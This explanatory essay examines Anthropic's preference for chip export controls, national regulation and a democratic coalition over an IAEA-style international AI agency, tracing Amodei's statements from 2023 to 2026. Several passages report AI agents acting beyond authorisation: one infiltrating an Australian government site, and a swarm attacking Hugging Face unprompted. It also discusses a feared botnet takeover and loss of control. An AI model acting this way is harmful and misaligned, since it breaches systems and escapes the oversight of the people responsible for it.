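# Anthropic's preference for export controls and national rules over a global AI body

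## What an international AI agency would do, and what Anthropic asks for instead

An international AI agency would be a standing body that states set up to write AI standards, carry out inspections, or enforce compliance. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far pressed for measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on how AI affects jobs. His examples did not include an international agency.

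Yet the risks he describes cross borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister said that an AI agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia has little legal control over how a company in San Francisco trains its models. The same week Amodei told the UN Security Council that "no company and no nation can manage this alone". This leaves open who should write the rules for AI and who should make sure that companies and states follow them.

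### Five functions, and how the IAEA performs them

The usual model for an international AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the autonomous body within the UN system that promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. Many academics have made similar proposals, but for different kinds of body. Maas and Villalobos found seven institutional models in their 2023 review of the literature, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Such an agency could have five separate functions: scientific assessment, common standards, verification, enforcement, and the sharing of benefits.

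Scientific assessment means establishing what a technology can do and how dangerous it is, so that governments argue from the same facts. The IAEA does this to a modest extent. Under Article VIII of its founding Statute, members should share information they judge helpful, and they must share the scientific results of work the agency assisted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a closer model. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the IPCC's repeated reviews of the research helped build a global consensus. AI already has the beginnings of an equivalent in the Independent International Scientific Panel, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025 and which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs.

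Common standards define safe practice for everyone. The IAEA's Statute empowers it to adopt safety standards, which bind the agency's own operations and any project that uses materials or equipment it has supplied, but apply elsewhere only if a state asks for them. An IAEA overview of nuclear law accordingly describes a mix of binding rules and advisory standards. AI standards would cover matters such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities and how to protect it from theft. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines these standards growing out of routine work, as the government institutes that test AI models agree on the best steps for a given test and each writes those steps into its national rules.

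Verification is checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it. IAEA inspectors check whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains. A declaration is correct if the declared plant holds what the state reported, and complete if the state left out no other plant. Completeness is much harder to establish. Most of the commitments that the IAEA checks are in a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA supplies the technical means of checking them, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes.

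Inspectors start by comparing the operating records a state keeps for its nuclear material with what they find. The Statute grants them "access at all times to all places and data" that they need for this, but only in states that have agreed to safeguards, the agency's term for its system of accounting and inspection. About 182 countries had voluntary safeguards agreements as of 2024, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025).

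Enforcement begins when inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership privileges. The agency must leave anything harsher to the Security Council, where, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. In June 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, who had no power to compel a reply, told his Board that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer the agency's questions or had given answers that were not technically credible.

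Sharing benefits gets less attention in discussions of AI, although it comes first in the IAEA's objectives, which are to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and then to guard against military use. Under the Statute, members can make nuclear material available to the agency, and other members can request some of it, along with equipment and expertise, for a civilian project. The Board must consider the needs of poorer regions when it decides. In return, the recipient promises not to use the help for military ends and accepts inspection. Belfield wants an AI agency to have the same two objectives. It would help countries acquire skills and computing infrastructure, which would give them a reason to submit to its rules.

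### What depends on countable material

Verification, enforcement and benefit-sharing all depend on the fact that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without particular materials that are hard to make. The Statute's short list of these materials includes plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in certain isotopes, anything containing these, and whatever else the Board adds. An inspector can weigh such material and compare the result with the state's records. The agency can supply it as a reward and ask for it back as a penalty. Scientific assessment and common standards don't depend on such materials, so they carry over to AI most easily.

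A trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. An inspector also has to test the model to find out what it can do, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this requires an inspector as capable as the model. Measuring uranium enrichment, by comparison, requires a good instrument but no knowledge of how to design a bomb. If that argument is right, inspection gets harder as models improve. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the differences between the two fields, and that several authors would rather combine parts of the IAEA with parts of other bodies, including the IPCC.

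Belfield replies that although a model may be intangible, making one requires physical resources. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations performed. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Another jump of the same size was possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would be hard to hide because it would occupy tens of millions of advanced chips and draw 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrow. Many steps in the production of advanced chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

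This answers part of the objection. Counting chips shows how large a training run could be, and monitoring the data centre might show whether one took place, but neither shows what the resulting model can do. An agency that monitors compute could therefore plausibly check a limit on very large training runs, but would find it much harder to check a promise not to build a model with a particular ability. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios assume progress will keep depending on ever more compute. He concedes that they become much less attractive if developers find ways to get the same results from far fewer chips, or to spread training across many small sites.

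### Export controls, and state and federal law

Anthropic prefers chip export controls, which act on the same bottleneck by having governments limit sales of advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to listed countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls. The bureau publishes technical thresholds, and a company needs a licence to ship a chip above them to a restricted destination. The bureau can grant the licence, grant it with conditions, or refuse it. Some of the rules also cover goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the present controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling access to processing power.

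The department's reach extends beyond hardware to AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define.

Unlike an inspection regime, an export control does not require the consent of the country it targets, so a government can impose it quickly. For the same reason, that government learns little about what the other country is doing with the chips it already has or makes for itself. Export controls are powerful at present because the hardware is so concentrated. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5.

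Export controls could also work together with an international agency. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its national rules for frontier AI. The export controls would provide the enforcement that the IAEA cannot provide alone. Belfield would admit any state that accepts inspection, which differs from Anthropic's version because Amodei wants to deny the chips to adversaries.

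In the United States, both the states and Congress can regulate AI companies. States may legislate on public safety and consumer protection within their borders, and Congress may regulate commerce across state lines. When state and federal laws conflict, the Constitution gives federal law priority, which is called preemption. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, and courts can also infer preemption, for example where a company could not obey both laws at once. A preemptive law may replace state rules with a national standard or simply remove them, as a moratorium on state AI laws without federal rules would. The difference matters to Anthropic because it backed several state transparency laws, including California's SB 53. These laws make developers disclose their safety practices and serious incidents but do not let a regulator block a model.

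### Anthropic's position and its two rivals

In broad terms, by late 2026 Anthropic wanted the United States and its allies to tighten their controls on chips and chipmaking machines to stay ahead of China. It wanted US law to go beyond transparency by having qualified outsiders test the largest models for four specific dangers and by giving the government the power to block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Abroad, it wanted democracies to form a coalition, an idea that Amodei called an "entente" in 2024. Members would share chips and the economic benefits of AI, coordinate their safety rules, and keep full authority over their own affairs, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. Agreement with rivals is a smaller part of the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for democratic governments to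 seek coordination with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again paired talks with China with "holding the line on export controls". He does not rule out international bodies, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists a global standards body among the forms of cooperation in his September essay, but the rest of the programme could go ahead without one.

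A rival position would give an international institution the main role in governing AI. At the Security Council meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. The opinion article in The Korea Times goes further, calling for voluntary pledges between companies to lead to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Supporters of this view can accept strict national laws, and even export controls, as steps towards an international system. They disagree with Anthropic about the end goal, because a coalition of democracies excludes the one other country close to the frontier.

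The other rival position is to sell American chips widely, keep rules light and have no global body. Amodei describes its commercial half as the instinct to "diffuse our technology stack around the world", and thinks it mistakes a technology on the scale of nuclear weapons for an ordinary export. The best-known advocates of the political half are in the White House. President Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, and he told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismissed "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN a year earlier. Even this administration does not follow the position completely. It restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026,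 and in September it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

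## What Amodei and Anthropic have said about international bodies since 2023

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. He argued that the few companies leading the field could not guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood, so the world had to come together to prevent misuse (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*).

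Supporters of an international agency often start from the same premise, that someone else has to vouch for AI products if their developers can't. Clark drew a more modest conclusion, saying the most useful thing to do now was to develop ways of testing AI systems for capabilities, misuses and safety flaws. OpenAI's leaders had already proposed an agency two months earlier. Clark's answer does not commit Anthropic to one, but it is compatible with creating one later, since inspectors would need tests to run.

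The governments at the meeting were not close to agreeing on anything more ambitious. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Amodei testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee the same month. His September 2026 essay still cites that testimony as an example of Anthropic's advocacy for "well-considered regulation".

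### From testing to a democratic lead

By February 2025 Anthropic was putting more weight on who led in AI. That month governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, which Anthropic later called a "missed opportunity". The first issue in its statement was the need for democracies to lead, so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to "establish global military dominance". Anthropic said that governing the AI supply chain, including chips, deserved much more attention. It also wanted the next summit to focus on security risks and the disruption of labour markets. It saw these issues as urgent because it forecast that by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI would resemble a new state populated by highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

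The Paris statement did ask for oversight of developers. More than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans, and Anthropic wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, partly through third-party evaluators. But each government would do this only "for developers building in their countries". The scheme had nobody else to test developers if their own government chose not to.

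Amodei talked about China at greater length on 10 March 2025, in an interview with Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the American leaders. This worried him, and he called export controls "quite essential".

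In the same interview, Amodei described a danger he later made his first candidate for an international agreement. Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels, and a model at the third level could let an unskilled person do things with chemical, biological or radiological weapons that now require something like a doctorate in virology. Without safeguards, Amodei said, the number of people able to cause such harm could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

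He also acknowledged that testing can prove little. Engineers can sometimes show mathematically that ordinary code will behave as specified, but they can't do this for an AI model. Anthropic and government institutes test models before release, but he said "there's no way to be sure" and that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. Inspectors from an international agency would face the same limit.

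Amodei kept to this position in his two long essays in the first half of 2026. In the January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party. Quartz described the restraint he recommended as narrow, evidence-based and the opposite of the "grand bargains" common in AI debates. In June he set out his proposed coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

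Outside observers described Anthropic's stance that summer in different terms. The Decoder emphasised the rivalry between blocs in its headline, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, while the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Anthropic was urging its rivals to pursue "an unprecedented regime of AI arms control". The two descriptions are more compatible than they sound, because much of the arms control of the Cold War consisted of agreements between the two superpowers, and neither had to hand its arsenal to an international agency. Anthropic could therefore favour arms control for AI without favouring an international agency.

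### The third step of the September plan

Until 2026 Amodei saw little point in a slowdown. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he compares using the 2023 models for that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

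He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

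Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult. In the third step, "the US and other democratic governments attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments", as far as possible and taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

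The Indian Express gives more detail on the third step, which amounts to a series of increasingly ambitious possible agreements with China. Amodei would start with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons and a requirement that developers test powerful models for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend). A more ambitious agreement might set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The most ambitious would be a full global pause, which he considers unlikely because verifying compliance would be extremely difficult.

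Each of these agreements would require more of the parties than the one before. Neither government has an obvious interest in helping terrorists make pathogens, so both would give up very little by banning such help. Compulsory testing could delay a product. A speed limit would restrict the research process that Amodei now considers the main source of progress, and an outsider would have to know what was happening inside a laboratory to check compliance.

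Amodei attaches conditions to all of this, arguing that American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese developers remain free to advance. He therefore wants the United States to keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants it to prevent the theft of models and their unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, both sides might have more room to negotiate limits later.

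That schedule fits badly with his own forecasts. Eleven days after publishing the essay, he told the Security Council that AI might become a "country of geniuses" in one or two years, perhaps less. If both estimates are right, negotiations on limits could begin after the systems they were meant to limit have arrived. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be most useful early, but unlike the ban on biological weapons assistance, it apparently has to wait for a wider lead.

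### The Security Council speech of 23 September 2026

France convened the Security Council meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, and Amodei spoke third, by video link. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, calls it the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, citing Security Council Report, which follows the Council's work. Meetings in 2023 and 2024 had covered AI more broadly. Amodei told the Council that AI was the most important global security issue. He said the two main risks were misuse and the loss of control over advanced models, and that both were serious enough for the Council to address, not only economic or technology ministries.

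dpa-AFX (2026) reports three suggestions. Amodei wanted "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He suggested that the Council could work to build evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology. And he asked for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News adds a fourth request, for international mechanisms to report serious safety incidents. According to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, he also called on states to work out how to verify what models are able to do.

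The speech made only the more modest proposals from the September essay. These three accounts of the speech contain no request for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and no mention of export controls or a democratic lead. The omission is unsurprising, since he was addressing a body on which China has a permanent seat and a veto, and was asking its members to put their differences aside.

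The speech covered some of the five functions an international agency might have: common standards, verification and perhaps part of scientific assessment. Some organisation would have to write the testing standards and revise them as models change. The same organisation or another would have to receive the incident reports and decide which governments may see them. A new UN body could do this work, as could the existing government institutes that test models, or an informal group of states. In these accounts, Amodei asked for several of an agency's functions but did not ask for an agency or choose among these options.

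Some other speakers went further. Barrot, for France, likened the framework he wanted to the regulation of nuclear technology. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. But the American delegate opposed any new structure for global governance.

Borenstein and Peltz summarise Amodei and Altman together as saying that countries, through the Security Council, have to set safeguards that amount to "actual controls". For Amodei, this is stronger than the proposals they then list. A common test is a control only if a model that fails it can't be released, and the reports do not show him asking the Council for such a rule. They also write that both men wanted to avoid concentrating the power of AI in one company or one country. This is consistent with Amodei's other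 writing in that his coalition has many members, but he also wants the United States to extend its lead.

In November Amodei restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The September version had democratic governments attempting to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Now the United States should "pursue international coordination with China on AI safety" while keeping its export controls. The new version names only one partner and drops the qualifiers "attempt" and "to the extent this is possible". In a footnote, Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, a two-country version of what he had requested at the UN. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement is now one of five principles for legislation, so it no longer depends on China's agreement.

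### What the record contains and what it lacks

| Date | Text | What it asks of other countries | Standing agency named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Clark's Security Council briefing | Cooperate against misuse; develop tests | Asks for testing methods, not a body |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's statement on the Paris summit | Keep democracies ahead; govern the chip supply chain; measure risks from developers at home | No |
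| March 2025 | Amodei's interview at the Council on Foreign Relations | Accept that the US will deny advanced chips to adversaries | Not in his answers on DeepSeek, chips and testing |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Sell no chips to the Chinese Communist Party | Not in Quartz's account |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Form a coalition of democracies, open to others that meet its standards | A coalition rather than an agency |
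| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Agree on a bioweapons ban, pre-release testing and perhaps a speed limit | A global standards body, in Kumari's summary |
| September 2026 | Amodei's Security Council speech | Agree on a bioweapons ban, testing standards, verification and incident reporting | Not in the press reports |
| November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Coordinate with the US on safety (China) | Not in the restated third step |

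The September essay comes closest to endorsing an institution, which Kumari's summary describes as a global standards body. Such a body would write rules but would not necessarily have the right to enter a data centre or examine a model.

The table lists no request for a standing body with powers of inspection, and no rejection of one. Amodei says that a full pause is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but neither claim rules out inspectors who check a narrower agreement. He may well have spoken for or against such a body in one of his many interviews, but if so, he and Anthropic have not made that position part of the programme they repeat.

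### Explanations for the reticence

Amodei does not explain in these texts why he leaves out an agency, so possible reasons have to come from his comments on related subjects and from critics' inferences about his motives.

Amodei mentions verification more often than any other difficulty. It explains his doubts about a global pause, but it explains his silence on international inspectors less well, since inspectors exist to check compliance. He wants very intrusive inspection. The embedded evaluators in his first step would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and he calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. He would draw them from organisations such as METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models. This could work in San Francisco, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government giving METR desks inside DeepSeek, or the US government letting a Chinese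 team into Anthropic. An international inspectorate is an obvious candidate for that job, so its absence from his third step is more noticeable.

Speed matters more. Amodei opened his June essay by likening political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September he wrote that "passing laws can take time", and that companies should therefore set voluntary standards in parallel. A treaty among rival powers would probably take longer than an act of Congress. Yet he pursued legislation alongside quicker measures even though it was slow, and he could have done the same with an international agency. His three-to-five-year plan for widening the American lead would also leave time to start designing one.

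Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory of how Anthropic influences the world may also matter, although he does not connect it with international bodies. In this theory, Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing talent. He describes these effects as decentralised and stronger than people think. Someone who believes this has less reason to want a central authority, at least for companies that compete for the same engineers. It is not obvious that the theory applies to a developer in China that recruits from a different pool. Amodei concedes that being the leading company speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy draws other companies into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and considers Anthropic's idea of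 the "top" woefully inadequate.

Some critics question whether the motives are commercial. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the call for a slowdown is a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the reading that Amodei's essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", but takes his worries at face value. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

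Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its support for the controls also serves its commercial interests. But those interests explain little about its position on an international agency. Anthropic supports a domestic regulator that could block its own products, which threatens its revenue more immediately than an international body that might take years to set up. An agency that bound every developer equally might even suit Anthropic, which says it wants to slow down without losing ground.

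The Trump administration's hostility to global governance gives Anthropic a practical reason to keep quiet about the subject. An international agency without the United States would have no authority over most frontier AI companies, and Anthropic needs the administration's help with chips. In October 2025 Anthropic published a statement by Amodei stressing the goals the company shares with the administration, and the footnote praising the hotline has a similar tone. Amodei does not say in these texts that he softened a proposal to suit the White House.

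The dates also suggest that avoiding a quarrel with Washington is not the full explanation. Clark asked for tests rather than an agency in 2023, when Joe Biden was president and American officials were less hostile to cooperation at the UN. And Amodei risked such a quarrel when he asked the Security Council for common global standards one day after President Trump attacked global control of AI at the General Assembly.

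**Distrust of autocracies** has the most support in Amodei's own words. He expresses it from the Paris statement through Part 2, where one of his reasons not to pause is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. An agency modeled on the IAEA would include China, probably with a seat on the governing board, and might have to share technology with China. The coalition he prefers would keep both the technology and the rule-making among democracies.

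The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls Amodei's argument about China "strange", partly because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Alberto quotes China's Global Times as accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

That accusation is too broad for his September proposal, since its narrow agreements would need China's signature. His distrust seems to affect when he would make agreements more than whom he would make them with. He would make limited deals with Beijing now, while the United States builds its lead, and leave the harder limits for later, when Washington could negotiate from greater strength. An agency founded today would bring China into the rule-making before that lead had grown, which is a good reason for Amodei not to ask for one yet. This is still an inference,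 because he has not said that he would support an agency once the lead was secure.

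## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead secured by chip export controls

Amodei wants the United States to build a lead before it negotiates the harder limits with China. His reasons have changed little since 2024, although he and Anthropic have spread them over several essays and papers. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems that outperform the best human experts in most fields are probably only a few years away.
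2. Such systems will be the main source of military and economic power, so a country without them could not stand up to a country that has them.
3. An autocracy whose systems matched or beat those of the democracies could repress its own people almost without limit and overpower other states.
4. Building the systems takes millions of advanced chips. Companies in democracies make those chips, China can't yet make enough of its own, and governments can stop the sales.
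5. Democracies that are far enough ahead can set the rules for AI, and can afford to build it more carefully.

Amodei concludes that democracies should deny China both the chips and the machines that make them. The final premise could include an international agency that sets rules, but in his version the leading democracies set the rules themselves.

### The entente of October 2024

Amodei set out the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about the good AI could do in fields such as medicine. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but saw "no strong reason" to think it would favour democracy or peace in the same way (quoted in Corr, 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Democracies would have to secure these themselves, and the entente was his plan for doing so. According to *The Hopium Wars*, a critique by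 an AI safety researcher at MIT, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, uses the same name for the strategy.

The coalition would begin by securing its own supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting advantage to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick. As the carrot, it would offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As more of them accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same deal and giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival.

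Amodei also hoped that AI would weaken autocracies from within. In the extracts that North (2025) reproduces, he suggests that democracies could use better AI to win the "information war" and to offer AI services that autocracies lack the technical means to block or monitor. Corr welcomes this as a peaceful route to democracy in China. But this aim also makes the coalition's offer of medical and economic benefits less attractive to the Chinese Communist Party, which most needs persuading, because the coalition hoped to end the Party's control of information.

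Amodei described his offer as "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly in December 1953 and that led to the IAEA, founded in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member. Amodei's offer also exchanges benefits for restraint, but it doesn't include an international agency. The IAEA applies the same conditions for help whatever a state's form of government, whereas a state that wanted the entente's help would have to support its political aims, and the entente would decide whether the state had done enough. North doubts that the precedent is encouraging, since the nuclear stand-off outlasted Atoms for Peace.

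### How soon, and how much power

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a person can, and works alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks such a model could be one or two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

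Amodei's evidence is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. As developers add compute and training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at almost every cognitive skill researchers can measure. Amodei is extrapolating from this trend, which has held for about a decade, and he says it may not continue.

The case for export controls depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. If powerful AI took twenty years to arrive, China might have a full chip industry by then, and the controls would have achieved much less. Amodei says he would oppose chip sales to China even on a longer timeline, but the claim that export controls may be the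 most important single action available to democracies is much easier to defend if powerful AI is close.

To illustrate the scale of the advantage, Amodei asked readers in June 2026 to imagine a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research, and so on. A nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

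Amodei argued in January that nuclear deterrence might not protect a country from a rival with powerful AI. The AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let one country dominate another through surveillance and propaganda, without ever creating a clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that none of this may be feasible but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also argues that countries can use drones and better security to defend against drone attacks and hackers, but only if their AI is about as good as the attacker's. Even a balance might not last, because recursive self-improvement could let the leading country pull further ahead.

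These are conjectures about weapons that don't exist, and Amodei presents them as risks rather than forecasts. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which is between a third and two-thirds of the gap that Amodei compares to Marines fighting swordsmen. Officials in Beijing who accept his premises would have to regard such a lead as a grave threat too. In a footnote to his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei says that the goal is to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine. But the entente seeks military superiority for the democracies, so this reassurance doesn't address China's security concerns.

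Amodei justifies this asymmetry by pointing to what autocracies might do with the technology. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. AI could do much of their work without refusing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites Xinjiang, where the security services have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also says that China's military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

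He thinks democracies could also abuse powerful AI. In January 2026, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely abuser, followed by democracies with strong AI, non-democratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He compared well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and noted that the safeguards against such abuse were already eroding in some democracies.

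Amodei would restrain them by law and by the coalition's rules. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing, and he would require coalition members to reject AI-powered repression. However, he named no body to judge whether a member still qualified. This would matter most if the United States no longer qualified, because it has most of the compute.

### DeepSeek and the falling cost of training

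The premise about chips was first tested publicly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a version of its V3 model with added reasoning skills. V3 came close to the best American models on some tasks, and DeepSeek said it had cost about $6 million to train. The share price of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then fell by about 17 percent. If a Chinese company could build such a capable model for so little money, chip controls no longer seemed to serve a purpose. Amodei told the publication ChinaTalk, in an interview about the essay, that many people were reacting without having followed the technology, and had noticed DeepSeek because it was Chinese.

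Amodei's reply in the DeepSeek essay starts with an invented example of a scaling curve. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. Engineers then find a trick that doubles efficiency, so the 40 percent model now costs $5 million. In practice, he says, a company still spends the full $10 million or more to get a better model instead of saving $5 million, because extra intelligence is so valuable. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, while spending on the best models keeps rising.

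Amodei then checks whether DeepSeek broke this pattern. He guesses that efficiency gains cut the cost of a given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so by early 2025 a company should have been able to match it for a third or a quarter of that. He also judges V3 worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. Together, these two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train without any breakthrough. The actual saving, from a few tens of millions to $6 million, was probably smaller. He concludes that V3 was "on-trend at best", and that what was new was that a Chinese company had been first to show the expected reduction.

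The $6 million also covered only one training run. Press reports said DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

This is a good answer to the claim that cheap training makes chips unimportant, at least at the frontier. But falling costs also limit what the controls can do. If costs fall fourfold each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $63 million in two years and $16 million in three. Export controls might keep China's best models behind America's best, but they cannot keep any particular ability away from China for long. Some abilities, such as guiding a terrorist through making a pathogen, are just as dangerous in a model that is three years out of date.

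Amodei seems to recognise this, because biological weapons are the main exception to his doubts about diplomacy. In January 2026 he called himself "generally a skeptic" about most kinds of international cooperation on AI, but he thought restraint on bioweapons had some chance. He also called for an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism and suggested that some uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity. These proposals don't include an agency, but they go beyond what export controls could achieve.

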